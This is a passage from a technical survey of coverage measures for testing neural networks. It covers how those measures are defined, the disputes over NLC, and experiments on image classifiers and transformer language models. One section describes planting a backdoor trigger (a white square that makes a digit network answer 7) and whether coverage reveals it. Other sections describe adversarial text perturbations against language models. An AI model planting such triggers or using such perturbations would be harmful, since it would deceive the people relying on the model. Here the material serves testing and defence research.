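A large k also requires many tests, because each test can reach at most one section per neuron. For k = 10,000, full coverage needs at least 10,000 tests. Ma and colleagues used this setting with 5,000 pictures from ImageNet. Those pictures could cover at most 50% of the sections, so the results of 13.5% for one network and 22.8% for another are less poor than they look.

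Boundary coverage resembles testing just above and below a limit, except that its limits come from the training data, whereas the 2 metres in R15 come from a requirement. Some of the goals may also be impossible to reach. If a ReLU neuron output zero for at least one training picture, no test can take it below its recorded range, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Boundary coverage of the alarm network's hidden layer could therefore never exceed 50%. Programs can also contain conditions that no test can make true, but a tester can usually read the code and explain why.

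Top-k patterns come closest to path coverage, since each pattern lists the most active neurons in each layer, from first to last. In large networks, almost every picture has its own pattern. The 5,000 ImageNet pictures produced 4,999 patterns in each of the two networks, even with k = 1, so the measure gave little more information than the number of pictures.

### Sign-sign coverage

Sun and colleagues based their criteria on MC/DC. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign replaces the true or false value. The sign is positive if the sum going into the neuron's ReLU is zero or more, and negative otherwise.

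Take a neuron A and a neuron B in the next layer. Two tests cover this pair of neurons if:

- A has a different sign in each test,
- every other neuron in A's layer has the same sign in both tests, and
- B has a different sign in each test.

The coverage figure is then:

sign-sign coverage = pairs of neurons that some two tests cover ÷ all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

A and B can also be groups of neurons, which Sun and colleagues call features, but the tester then has to choose the groups. With single neurons, the tester has no threshold or number of sections to set, an advantage over the measures in *DeepGauge*.

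The alarm network has two pairs from the hidden layer to the output, h1 with the alarm score and h2 with the alarm score. The score has no ReLU, so its sign is positive when the alarm sounds. Three tests cover both pairs in the faulty network.

| Readings (x1, x2) | Sum into h1 | Sum into h2 | Alarm score | Faulty network | R15 requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | No alarm | No alarm |
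| (8, 0) | 7 | −9 | 0.4 | Alarm | Alarm |
| (0, 4) | −5 | 3 | 2 | Alarm | Alarm |

Between (0, 0) and (8, 0), h1 and the score change sign while h2 stays negative. Between (0, 0) and (0, 4), h2 and the score change sign while h1 stays negative. Sign-sign coverage from the hidden layer to the output is 100%, and all three tests pass. The network still fails to raise the alarm whenever x1 is more than 2 and at most 6 metres higher than x2.

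No pair of tests that covers h1 can reveal the fault, whether or not it uses 8 metres. In one test of the pair, h1 must be positive and the alarm must sound. When x1 is higher, the faulty network sounds the alarm only above 6 metres, where an alarm is correct. In the other test, both neurons must be negative, so the readings are less than a metre apart and silence is correct. The tester could find the fault only with a test that the criterion doesn't require, such as (4, 0).

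Sign-sign coverage is also weaker evidence than MC/DC about what caused a change. In the usual MC/DC pair, all the other conditions keep their values, but in a sign-sign pair the other neurons in the layer only have to keep their signs. An example that Sun and colleagues use to explain their definition shows the problem. Neuron A's activation falls from 0.4 to 0. The weight from A to neuron B is 2, so this change by itself would take B's sum from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. Another neuron in A's layer rises from 0 to 2 without changing sign, and its weight of −7 takes B's sum down to −14. The two tests cover the pair, even though A alone would not have changed B's sign.

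Sun and colleagues added three variants because a neuron can have a large effect without changing sign. In value-sign coverage, A's value changes significantly, no neuron in its layer changes sign, and B changes sign. In sign-value coverage, A changes sign and B changes only in value. In value-value coverage, both change only in value. The tester decides how large a change in value must be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required B's sum to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage, choices they call experimental.

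Value-sign coverage could help with the alarm network. Starting from (8, 0), a program could search for the closest readings at which h1 is still positive but the alarm is off. Sun and colleagues use this kind of search. Here it would end at a difference of about 6 metres, and a tester who checked that result against R15 would find the fault. But (2, 0) and (8, 0) also satisfy value-sign coverage if a change in h1 from 1 to 7 is large enough, and both of those tests pass. The team would get the same coverage percentage with either pair of tests.

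These criteria are a compromise between neuron coverage, which is too easy, and coverage of every activation pattern, which is usually impossible. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, except possibly for neurons whose sum is exactly zero. This is because a neuron that changes sign must be positive in one of the two tests. On ten networks with a few hundred neurons each, their search achieved 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage. But the number of neuron pairs grows quickly, and two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million. Yuan and colleagues left the criterion out of their experiments on larger networks because they found it computationally infeasible.

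### Surprise coverage

The measures so far describe which neurons a test activates, but not how unusual the network's overall response is. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) compare the network's response to each test with its responses to the training data. They expect networks to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and they want a test suite's inputs to range from familiar to very unfamiliar.

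For each input, they record an activation trace, which is the list of activations of all neurons or of those in a chosen layer. They propose two ways to calculate how surprising a trace is. The first uses the density of training traces around the new one:

likelihood-based surprise = −log(density of training traces at the new trace)

The density estimate comes from placing a small bell curve on every training trace and averaging the heights of all the curves at the new trace. Surprise is higher when fewer training traces are nearby.

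The other calculation is for classifiers:

distance-based surprise = a ÷ b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace that the network put in the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in a different class. A high value means the new input is far from its own class compared with the gap between classes.

To turn either calculation into a coverage measure, the tester chooses an upper limit U and divides the values from 0 to U into n equal intervals, or buckets:

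surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test ÷ n

Suppose the alarm network's training data were (0, 0), (2, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 4), all of which the faulty network classifies correctly. Distance-based surprise in the hidden layer then has these values for three new tests:

| Readings (x1, x2) | Trace (h1, h2) | a | b | Surprise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.03 | Correct |
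| (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 | 3.16 | 0.63 | Missed alarm |
| (12, 0) | (11, 0) | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | Correct |

Surprise shows that (4, 0) is much less familiar than (1.9, 0), which neuron coverage at a threshold of zero can't do. But with ten buckets between 0 and 1, (4, 0) and (12, 0) fall into the same bucket, so a team that had already tested (12, 0) would not need (4, 0) to fill it.

Surprise coverage has no close counterpart among the measures for code. Kim, Feldt and Yoo warn that it differs from structural coverage. It has no finite set of targets, because an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising, so the tester has to set the limit U. They compare this with path coverage, where testers also have to set a bound because the number of paths may be infinite. A very surprising input may also be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals.

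The results also depend on which layer the tester chooses. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cite an example in which surprise was used to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. One layer scored 0.99 and another layer of the same network scored 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They also found that surprise can be highly sensitive to randomness in training, so a team that retrains its network may get different surprise values for the same tests, even if accuracy is about the same.

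Calculating distance-based surprise is slow because the program compares every test with every training example. Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours for one suite of ImageNet pictures, while the faster measures took a few minutes. Weiss and colleagues reduced the time by up to 97% with a better implementation of the same calculation, and also tried using only a sample of the training data.

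Some later measures track influence through the network. Among the path-based measures, DeepPath considers sequences of linked connections, according to *Themis* (2024). Neuron Path Coverage, also path-based, joins the neurons most critical to a decision into a path across the layers. Importance-based measures such as DeepImportance focus on the neurons that contribute most to the network's output.

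### Whether a continuous score can be a coverage criterion

Thresholds, sections and buckets all divide continuous activations into separate groups. Yuan and colleagues consider this a mistake, because very different activations can end up in the same group. They also argue that neurons in the same layer work together, so counting them individually misses how their activations vary together.

They also base an argument on the dependence on settings. They measured how much the CIFAR-10 test pictures added to the coverage that ResNet50 already had from its training data. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 rose by 0.026 percentage points, so the tests might seem to have added almost nothing. For the same pictures and network, the number of top-10 patterns rose by 10,000, one for each picture, which might suggest that every test was valuable.

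Yuan and colleagues therefore drew up eight requirements for a good measure. Four are about what it should describe: the continuous values of activations, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs, and the density of that distribution. The other four are practical. A measure should be able to use the training data, run efficiently on modern hardware, need little computation to update after each test, and have no settings. They judged that no existing measure met all eight, so they designed a new one, Neural Coverage (NLC), and presented it at a leading software engineering conference in 2023.

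NLC uses variance, the average squared distance of a neuron's activations from their mean, to measure how widely the activations are spread. It uses covariance to measure how far two neurons rise and fall together. For a layer with m neurons, the calculation adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by m²:

NLC of a layer = sum of |covariance of neurons i and j| over all i and j ÷ m²

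A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, and each pair of different neurons appears twice in the sum. The network's NLC is the total over all layers.

For the tests (2, 0) and (0, 4), h1 has a variance of 0.25, h2 has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is −0.75. The hidden layer's NLC is therefore (0.25 + 2.25 + 2 × 0.75) ÷ 4 = 1.

To check their measure, Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 ordinary test pictures with noisy copies of just 100 of them. They assumed that a good measure should score the ordinary pictures highest, followed by 100,000 noisy copies and then 10,000 noisy copies. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, these were the increases over the training data:

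| Measure | Ordinary pictures | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10) | 8.89 points | 40.50 points | 40.01 points |

Only NLC produced the expected order.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question both this comparison and the measure. (Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also helped invent surprise coverage, one of the measures that Yuan and colleagues had criticised.) They object that diversity depends on the point of view. Noisy copies that look alike to a person may produce very different activations, so nobody can assume which suite is more diverse. They are right that the expected order isn't an established fact, but a team that wants to know how its detector handles different pedestrians would learn more from 10,000 different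 pictures than from any number of noisy copies of 100 pictures.

Their objections to the formula are more serious. A coverage figure should never fall when someone adds a test, but NLC can. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they updated the value only when it rises. In the example, a tester who starts with +10 and −10 then ignores the other two tests and reports 100. But a tester who starts with +5 and −5 gets 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises this to 62.5. Their results differ by 37.5 even though both testers used the same four tests.

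Kim and colleagues checked whether the order matters in real networks by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three networks and two datasets. The highest and lowest NLC results differed by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. When they left the order unchanged, the result was always the same. A 10% difference may be tolerable in a research comparison, but not in a target a project has to reach.

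The update rule can also exclude a test that reveals a fault. Suppose the suite for the faulty alarm network contains (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), which all pass. The hidden layer's NLC is then 4.22. Adding (4, 0), which reveals the fault, would lower the NLC to 3.25, because h1's activation of 3 lies between the values it already had. A tester who kept only the tests that raise NLC would discard (4, 0).

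NLC has no maximum either, so a team can't tell what share of the testing it has done or stop at 100%. Yuan and colleagues don't try to set a maximum, since nobody can currently eliminate every wrong prediction, and they advise developers to raise the value as high as they can. They also suggest that when the value stops rising, the tests have generally explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. This is a weak stopping rule, because if a team tests the pedestrian network only with daytime pictures, NLC will probably level off before the team has tried any taken at night.

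Adding up the layers also lets the last one dominate. Kim and colleagues found that it supplied more than 89% of the total in every case they examined, so the total reflects very little of the other layers. They recommend reporting each layer separately. They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume the activations occupy, but concede that this would not solve the fundamental problems.

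Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could still guide a program that generates tests, where a higher score only has to lead the search towards useful tests. They object to calling it a coverage criterion, because developers need to be able to use a criterion to set goals and to know when they have met them.

The dispute exposes a trade-off in using a finite list of goals. The list makes it easy to ensure that coverage never falls as tests are added, doesn't depend on their order and has a maximum. But creating it requires dividing the activations into groups, which means choosing settings and losing detail. NLC avoids both problems but has no such list. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure might still satisfy the conditions about added tests and order, perhaps by measuring the volume that the activations cover, but it could take a lot of computation and be hard to express as a percentage.

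For deciding when to stop testing, Kim and colleagues have the better argument, and a finite list is worth the loss of detail. A project or a standard would have to fix the settings in advance, because otherwise a team could reach its target by lowering a threshold. The tester has to choose a neuron's dividing lines without a requirement to work from, whereas in hand-written code the programmer has already drawn them to meet one.

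## What experiments show about neuron coverage

A coverage measure helps a tester only if test suites with higher coverage are also better in some other way, such as revealing more faults or containing a wider range of inputs. Most experiments on this question are from 2019 to 2022 and used small image networks, so they are now outdated. A study from October 2026 examines similar questions for language models.

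### High coverage from very few inputs

At a low threshold, about 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage as LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, processed 10,000 standard test images. Neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage reached their maximum after 10% of the images, while k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rose more gradually.

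LeNet-5 gets about 720 of the 10,000 pictures wrong. With the pictures in random order, a team that stopped testing when neuron coverage stopped rising would see only about 72 of these mistakes.

The experiments that introduced the finer measures also did not control for the size of the test suite. The measures' inventors added adversarial examples to a suite of ordinary pictures and took the resulting rise in coverage as a sign that coverage reflects the ability to find faults, although the suite had also grown. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* separates the two explanations with a small experiment on LeNet-5. A suite of 5,000 ordinary pictures had 61.53% k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 68.77%.

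*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) summarises a related objection by Li and colleagues (2019). Coverage-guided tools had found many faults, but Li and colleagues thought this was more likely because the tools were also searching for adversarial examples. For instance, Pei and colleagues' tool tried both to activate new neurons and to make several networks disagree, so we can't tell from its results alone which goal produced the failures.

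### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately varied neuron coverage. They started with two standard methods of creating adversarial examples, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Both make small changes to a picture's pixels that increase the network's error. They then added a second goal of spreading activity evenly over the neurons in a layer. By giving this goal more or less weight, they could produce test suites with higher or lower neuron coverage from the same kind of pictures.

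The experiment used eight networks: four that recognise digits, two that classify small colour photographs, and two that steer a car. It generated 2,095 test suites, each starting as 100 pictures with every class equally represented. Neuron coverage was measured at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave 64 results each for fault detection, how natural the pictures looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

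| What should improve with coverage | How they measured it | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Share of altered pictures that the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two scores from research on generating images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the answers | An index that ecologists use for species | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

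A strong correlation here means at least 0.7. Of the two naturalness scores, one is high if each picture clearly shows one class and the suite contains many classes, and the other compares the altered pictures with the originals. Both scores were designed for photographs, so Harel-Canada and colleagues left the digits out of this part.

The result for evenness arises because pictures of some classes activate more neurons than others, so a program that tries to raise coverage pushes the network's answers towards those classes. If the digit 8 activated the most neurons, for example, the program would tend to turn other digits into pictures that the network classifies as an 8, and the tester would learn little about the network's other mistakes.

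Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Their fault-detection figures support only the weaker conclusion that there is no consistent relationship. Most of the 33 negative correlations are weak, and only one is strong, at −0.83. In seven of the eight combinations of method and threshold, the average over the networks is between −0.08 and 0.10. A tester also can't know in advance what the correlation will be for a given network, method and threshold. For one digit network, it was −0.67 with CW at a threshold of 0, 0.76 with CW at 0.2, and −0.16 with PGD at 0.2.

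The method may also have produced some of the negative results, because a program with two goals usually does worse on each. On average, the networks got 65% of the altered pictures wrong without the coverage goal, but only 35% when that goal had the heaviest weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about coverage as a target for generating tests than about coverage as a way to judge an existing suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless.

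### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

Developers can repair a network by retraining it on inputs it got wrong. If coverage helps testers choose valuable inputs, retraining on those inputs should make the network more robust, meaning that small changes to an input are less likely to cause errors.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on digits and small photographs. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, for a total of 100 networks. They calculated 25 metrics for each, including eight measures of coverage and two of robustness. One robustness measure gives an upper limit on how strongly a network's output can react to a change in its input, and the other estimates the smallest change that could alter its answer.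 Coverage and robustness had only a limited correlation, and improving coverage did not help improve robustness.

Yan and colleagues tracked this process in eight image networks. In each of ten steps, they added 250 altered pictures to the training data, choosing those that raised coverage most. They then retrained the network on each version of the data and measured its robustness in 11 ways. Coverage grew, but none of the 11 measures improved steadily. Retraining can make a network slightly more or less robust by chance, so steady improvement could be absent even if coverage helped. But the correlations between coverage and robustness over all the networks were also low, between −0.4 and 0.4.

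Yan and colleagues also compared PGD, which ignores coverage, with DeepHunter, a tool that alters pictures at random and uses coverage to decide which ones to alter further. Each produced 1,000 pictures per network. The networks got between 61.7% and 94.4% of DeepHunter's pictures wrong, compared with 88.7% to 100% of PGD's. The error rate was higher with PGD on seven of the eight networks. PGD also changed individual pixels far less, but they concede that this comparison is unfair to DeepHunter, because it can rotate a picture, which changes many pixels a lot without changing what the picture shows.

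A further experiment limited how much PGD's images could change coverage, and the images still misled the networks almost every time. A test suite can therefore gain many failing tests while its coverage hardly changes.

Retraining improved accuracy mainly on the kind of picture used in the retraining. For the three networks that read house numbers from street photographs, retraining on coverage-guided pictures raised accuracy on such pictures by 5 to 7 percentage points, but accuracy against PGD stayed at about 1% or less. Retraining with PGD raised accuracy against PGD to between 44.6% and 50.6%, but lowered accuracy on the coverage-guided pictures by about 5 points.

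### What the 2022 replication confirmed

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work of Yan and colleagues and extended it to satellite pictures and a larger network. Its main results agreed with theirs. Robustness did not rise steadily with coverage, and PGD and a similar method found more failures than DeepHunter. Retraining with these two methods again failed to protect the networks against DeepHunter's pictures.

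Yang and colleagues also tested more directly whether coverage matters. They retrained some networks on misclassified pictures that raise coverage and others on misclassified pictures that don't. If coverage were a good guide to which failures are valuable, the pictures that raise it should have produced better networks. They found no significant difference on any of 11 measures of quality. The p-values, which are the probabilities that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, all above the usual significance limit of 0.05. Two were fairly close to that limit, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit.

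Coverage did better in Chen and colleagues' experiment on Java code, where choosing tests that raised coverage led to more detected faults. The comparison is not exact, because Yang and colleagues measured the quality of retrained networks, not the number of faults detected.

The replication did not confirm one of the original explanations. Retraining a network against PGD had not protected it against DeepHunter, or vice versa, and Yan and colleagues attributed this to the different ways the two methods alter pictures. PGD can make only changes for which a program can calculate the slope of the error, such as brightening single pixels. DeepHunter can also rotate or blur a picture.

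To test this, Yang and colleagues made two versions of DeepHunter. One could only adjust contrast, brightness and individual pixels or add noise. The other could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur images. Retraining with PGD did not protect the networks better against the first version than against the second, as it should have if the explanation were correct. So DeepHunter and PGD reveal different failures even when they make similar kinds of changes. That is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't show that coverage causes the difference.

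### Varied suites and a hidden trigger

Coverage could still be useful if it showed how varied a test suite is. Usman and colleagues tested this with six sets of 800 pictures of digits, which contained one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits. They calculated coverage for 14 combinations of measures and settings, and 11 were highest for the set with all ten digits. The other three had the same value for every set. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 was always 100%, while sign-sign coverage and one of its variants were always 0%. The network's accuracy was between 95% and 98% on every set, so accuracy would not have shown that some sets were much less varied than others.

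Next, they replaced up to 10% of the pictures in a suite of 1,000 with adversarial examples. Coverage rose for ten of the 14 combinations, but neuron coverage rose at only one of its four thresholds. The suites were all the same size, so the increase can't have come from additional tests. But they didn't test harmless alterations for comparison, so the increase could have come from the unfamiliar look of the altered pictures rather than the mistakes those pictures caused.

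Usman and colleagues also tried a backdoor, which is a different kind of fault. They put a small white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training pictures, and the network learned to classify digits with that square as 7s. It classified 98.63% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 10.38% of those with the square. A backdoor is an unintended function, like the leftover condition x1 = 999 in the hand-written alarm rule.

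As the share of pictures with the white square rose to 10%, coverage increased for five of the 14 combinations: k-multisection coverage with both of its settings, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and top-k neuron coverage with a very large k. Neuron coverage and the sign-sign family stayed almost the same or fell slightly. MC/DC is particularly useful for finding unintended functions in code, but its adaptation to neurons didn't reveal the one triggered by the square. The five successful measures would be of limited help to a tester, because they reacted to pictures that already contained the trigger, and a tester who had never thought of a white square would first have to come across one by luck.

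The results most favourable to neuron coverage come from *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, which controls for suite size and covers ten pairs of networks and datasets, including speech and text. It compares coverage with the share of tests that fail and with the number of classes in the suite.

| Measures | Share of failing tests, all classes in the suite | Share of failing tests, only 10% of the classes | Number of classes |
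|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, top-k, k-multisection and importance-driven coverage | No positive correlation | Positive | Positive |
| Both kinds of surprise coverage | Positive | Positive | No clear positive correlation |

The results in the first row probably arise because activations differ more between classes than between correct and incorrect answers within a class. When a suite contains every class, the differences between classes may hide any effect of the failures. The study therefore recommends using the measures in the first row to generate tests from a few classes at a time, and using surprise coverage to look for failures. It also warns that a search guided by surprise coverage may keep finding failures in the same few classes.

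### Language models in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* by Ren, Song and colleagues (October 2026). They studied transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks included classifying news articles, judging the sentiment of film reviews, translating and summarising. They chose seven coverage measures that were fast enough for networks of this size.

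The experiments on classification tasks started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. To these they added either 5,000 noisy copies, with small changes that left the model's answer the same, or 5,000 adversarial copies, with small changes that made it wrong. In one example, the answer stayed the same when "How" became "Htow" but changed when "medicine" became "medicwne". Both additions double the size of the suite, but only the adversarial copies add errors, so this design avoids the main flaw of the early experiments.

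The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed to coverage, with the noisy copies first and the adversarial copies second.

| Measure | Decoder-only models, such as Llama | Encoder-only models, such as BERT | Encoder-decoder models, such as T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 and 4.1 | 2.4 and 2.6 | 2.8 and 3.0 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 and 4.2 | 2.8 and 2.9 | 4.2 and 4.4 |
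| Boundary coverage | 21.6 and 22.1 | 19.3 and 19.8 | 20.8 and 19.9 |

On average, the errors added only 0.32% (0.28% in one passage of the detailed results) to what the noise had already added. In decoder-only models, however, the adversarial copies raised neuron coverage more than twice as much as the noisy ones did. Several of the smaller differences were also statistically significant, so coverage seems to contain a faint signal about errors, but it is too weak to use. A tester who sees boundary coverage jump by 20 points can't tell whether the new texts expose mistakes or merely contain typing errors.

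The measures were much better at distinguishing varied suites from repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites made of many slightly altered copies of a few texts. They expected coverage to be highest for the originals and lowest for the smaller suite of copies. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. Most exceptions involved either NLC, which can fall when someone adds a test, or neuron coverage at a low threshold. For example, BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was 100% for every suite.

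Kim and colleagues object to assuming an order of this kind, but their objection applies less to an experiment by Ren and colleagues, because the number of classes can be counted. The experiment compared three sets: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts divided between two classes. Coverage rose from each set to the next in 30 of 33 combinations.

Using coverage to count classes is less useful than it sounds. If the texts have labels, a team can count the classes directly without running the model. Coverage would be more helpful for unlabelled data. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to select a balanced sample when a team can label only some of its texts.

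The final experiment used coverage to guide a program that generates tests. The program altered 1,000 starting texts until it had 10,000 new ones. If a new text didn't mislead the model but raised coverage, the program kept it and altered it again.

| What guided the program | Adversarial examples among 10,000 new texts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
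| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the improvement as 4.56%, while the introduction gives 3.35%. The detailed results support the abstract, since the share rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of 4.56 percentage points. This means the program found 29% more adversarial examples with all three measures than without them. Ren and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but it took less than five minutes of extra computing, which many testers would consider worthwhile. For translation and summarising, the extra time was over two hours.

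Neuron coverage by itself contributed almost nothing. Its 15 additional examples are well within chance, because two random runs of this size could easily differ by 50. The gain from the other measures is too large to be chance, but the objection by Li and colleagues may still apply. A text that raises coverage goes back into the queue, so the program can alter it several times. Repeated changes may mislead a model more often, regardless of why the text was kept. A program that returned randomly chosen texts to the queue equally often would be a fairer comparison.

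Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama, with 7 billion, so nothing in their results suggests that coverage becomes more informative as models grow. But 7 billion parameters is small by the standards of late 2026, and most of their models were released in 2018 or 2019. Their results are good evidence about small transformers, but extending them to the largest ones is only a reasonable guess. Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activation over all the words in a text, which could hide an unusual response to a single word.

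### What counts as a fault in a network

Most of these experiments treat an adversarial example as a fault. Yan and colleagues compare the network to a program, a wrong classification to a bug, and retraining to a repair. Adversarial examples are also practical because they come with a test oracle. If the change to a picture is small enough, the original label is still correct, so nobody has to label thousands of new pictures.

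However, many failing inputs can come from a single fault. A program could generate 10,000 failing tests for the faulty alarm network that all reveal the same planted fault. A study that counted failing tests would rate this suite far above one with five failing tests for five different mistakes. Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem for Java because developers had recorded and corrected each fault separately. Networks have no such list, since retraining changes many weights at once and doesn't show how many separate mistakes there were.

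Whether an adversarial example is a fault depends on the requirements. If the pedestrian detector is required to tolerate small changes in brightness, a failure caused by such a change is clearly a verification failure. A failure that requires precisely adjusting thousands of pixels matters a great deal if attackers can reach the system, but perhaps very little if they can't. Yan and colleagues compare heavily altered pictures to inputs that violate a program's stated preconditions, and failing on such inputs isn't considered a fault in the program.

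Adversarial examples also leave out some of the most important faults. They are usually slight variations of pictures the team already has. If the team has no pictures of wheelchair users, altering the pixels of other pedestrians won't produce any. A more relevant experiment would remove a group of people from the training and test data, then check whether a coverage report leads testers to notice the gap. The closest of these experiments is the one in which Usman and colleagues planted a backdoor, which neuron coverage failed to detect.

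### Which conclusions survive

Defenders of neuron coverage can point out that code coverage has a similar weakness. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between code coverage and fault detection fell, sometimes to about zero, when they compared test suites of the same size. Harel-Canada and colleagues mention this parallel themselves. A weak correlation shouldn't be enough to reject neuron coverage if it isn't enough to reject code coverage.

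A team can trace a gap in code coverage to its cause, which is valuable even if coverage predicts nothing about the number of remaining faults. Gaps in neuron coverage are not traceable in this way. Usman and colleagues tested a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line, and about a third of its neurons stayed inactive for all 7,386 test pictures. They suspect that the test set, which came from a simulator, is too narrow. But they also say that an uncovered neuron in another network may be unnecessary, and a coverage report can't distinguish these two cases. The value of neuron coverage therefore depends much more on whether it predicts something useful.

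There is a strong case against using high neuron coverage as evidence of thorough testing. Ordinary test images reach maximum coverage long before they reveal most of a network's mistakes, so the case holds whether or not adversarial examples are the right kind of fault to study. The case that raising coverage makes a test suite worse is much weaker. It is based mainly on one method of raising coverage in small image networks, and Ren and colleagues found a modest benefit when they used coverage to guide a search in language models.

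The evidence linking neuron coverage to the variety of a test suite is fairly good, since three separate studies found a link when comparing suites of equal size. The evidence applies mostly to the finer measures and to thresholds high enough that coverage isn't already complete. If a team has two equally large collections of unlabelled road pictures and can afford to label only one, it is sensible to choose the one with clearly higher k-multisection coverage. The team would still have to look at the pictures to find out whether they include anyone in a wheelchair.

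## Other evidence that can do the work of coverage

For hand-written code, one coverage report helps a team find untested requirements, find unintended functions and decide when to stop testing. No single measure does all of this for a neural network, but different methods can do each job. Lists of operating conditions and planted training mistakes are good at revealing untested requirements. Mathematical proof can rule out unintended behaviour within stated limits, and statistics can give a team a reason to stop testing.

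### Counting conditions instead of neurons

The most direct way to find untested requirements is to list the conditions in which the network has to work, called its operational domain. Suppose the pedestrian detector has to work in four kinds of weather, in three kinds of lighting and on five types of road. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations, and coverage is the share of them that appear in at least one test.

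The number grows quickly as the list gets longer, so a team may settle for covering every pair of conditions, such as fog with night or night with roundabout. There are 12 pairs of weather and lighting, 20 of weather and road, and 15 of lighting and road, which makes 47. Each test covers three pairs, and these 20 tests cover them all:

| | Motorway | Country road | City street | Junction | Roundabout |
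|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Day | Dusk | Night | Day | Dusk |
| **Rain** | Dusk | Night | Day | Dusk | Night |
| **Fog** | Night | Day | Dusk | Night | Day |
| **Snow** | Day | Dusk | Night | Day | Dusk |

The team needs at least 20 tests, because weather and road alone have 20 pairs and each test covers only one of them. If the team adds six kinds of road user, including people in wheelchairs, the number of possible combinations rises from 60 to 360, but 30 tests can still cover every pair. But a detector that fails only at roundabouts in fog at night would pass all 20 tests in the table, because the only test at a foggy roundabout is in daylight.

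A gap in this kind of coverage is easy to diagnose. If the report lists "wheelchair user, night" as untested, anyone can understand it, and the team can trace the gap to missing pictures or a missing requirement, as it would for code. If the combination can't occur or the car isn't meant to drive in those conditions, the team records the reason. The method would also have exposed the problem in the experiment with stars and moons, where a network learned each shape's position instead of its appearance. Two shapes in four corners make eight combinations, and the training pictures contained only four.

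But one picture is weak evidence about a whole combination, because "rain, dusk, junction" covers many scenes. A team therefore needs a minimum number of pictures for each combination, and the list doesn't determine that number. The list also contains only what somebody thought of. Checking tests against an agreed list is verification, but deciding what belongs on it is validation, which the team should do with people who might notice what is missing.

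### Conditions learned from the data

Input distribution coverage applies the same idea to features that a second network finds in the data. This second network is usually a variational autoencoder. Its encoder reduces each picture to a short list of numbers, and its decoder builds an approximate copy of the picture from them. If training goes well, each number describes one feature, such as stroke thickness in a handwritten digit.

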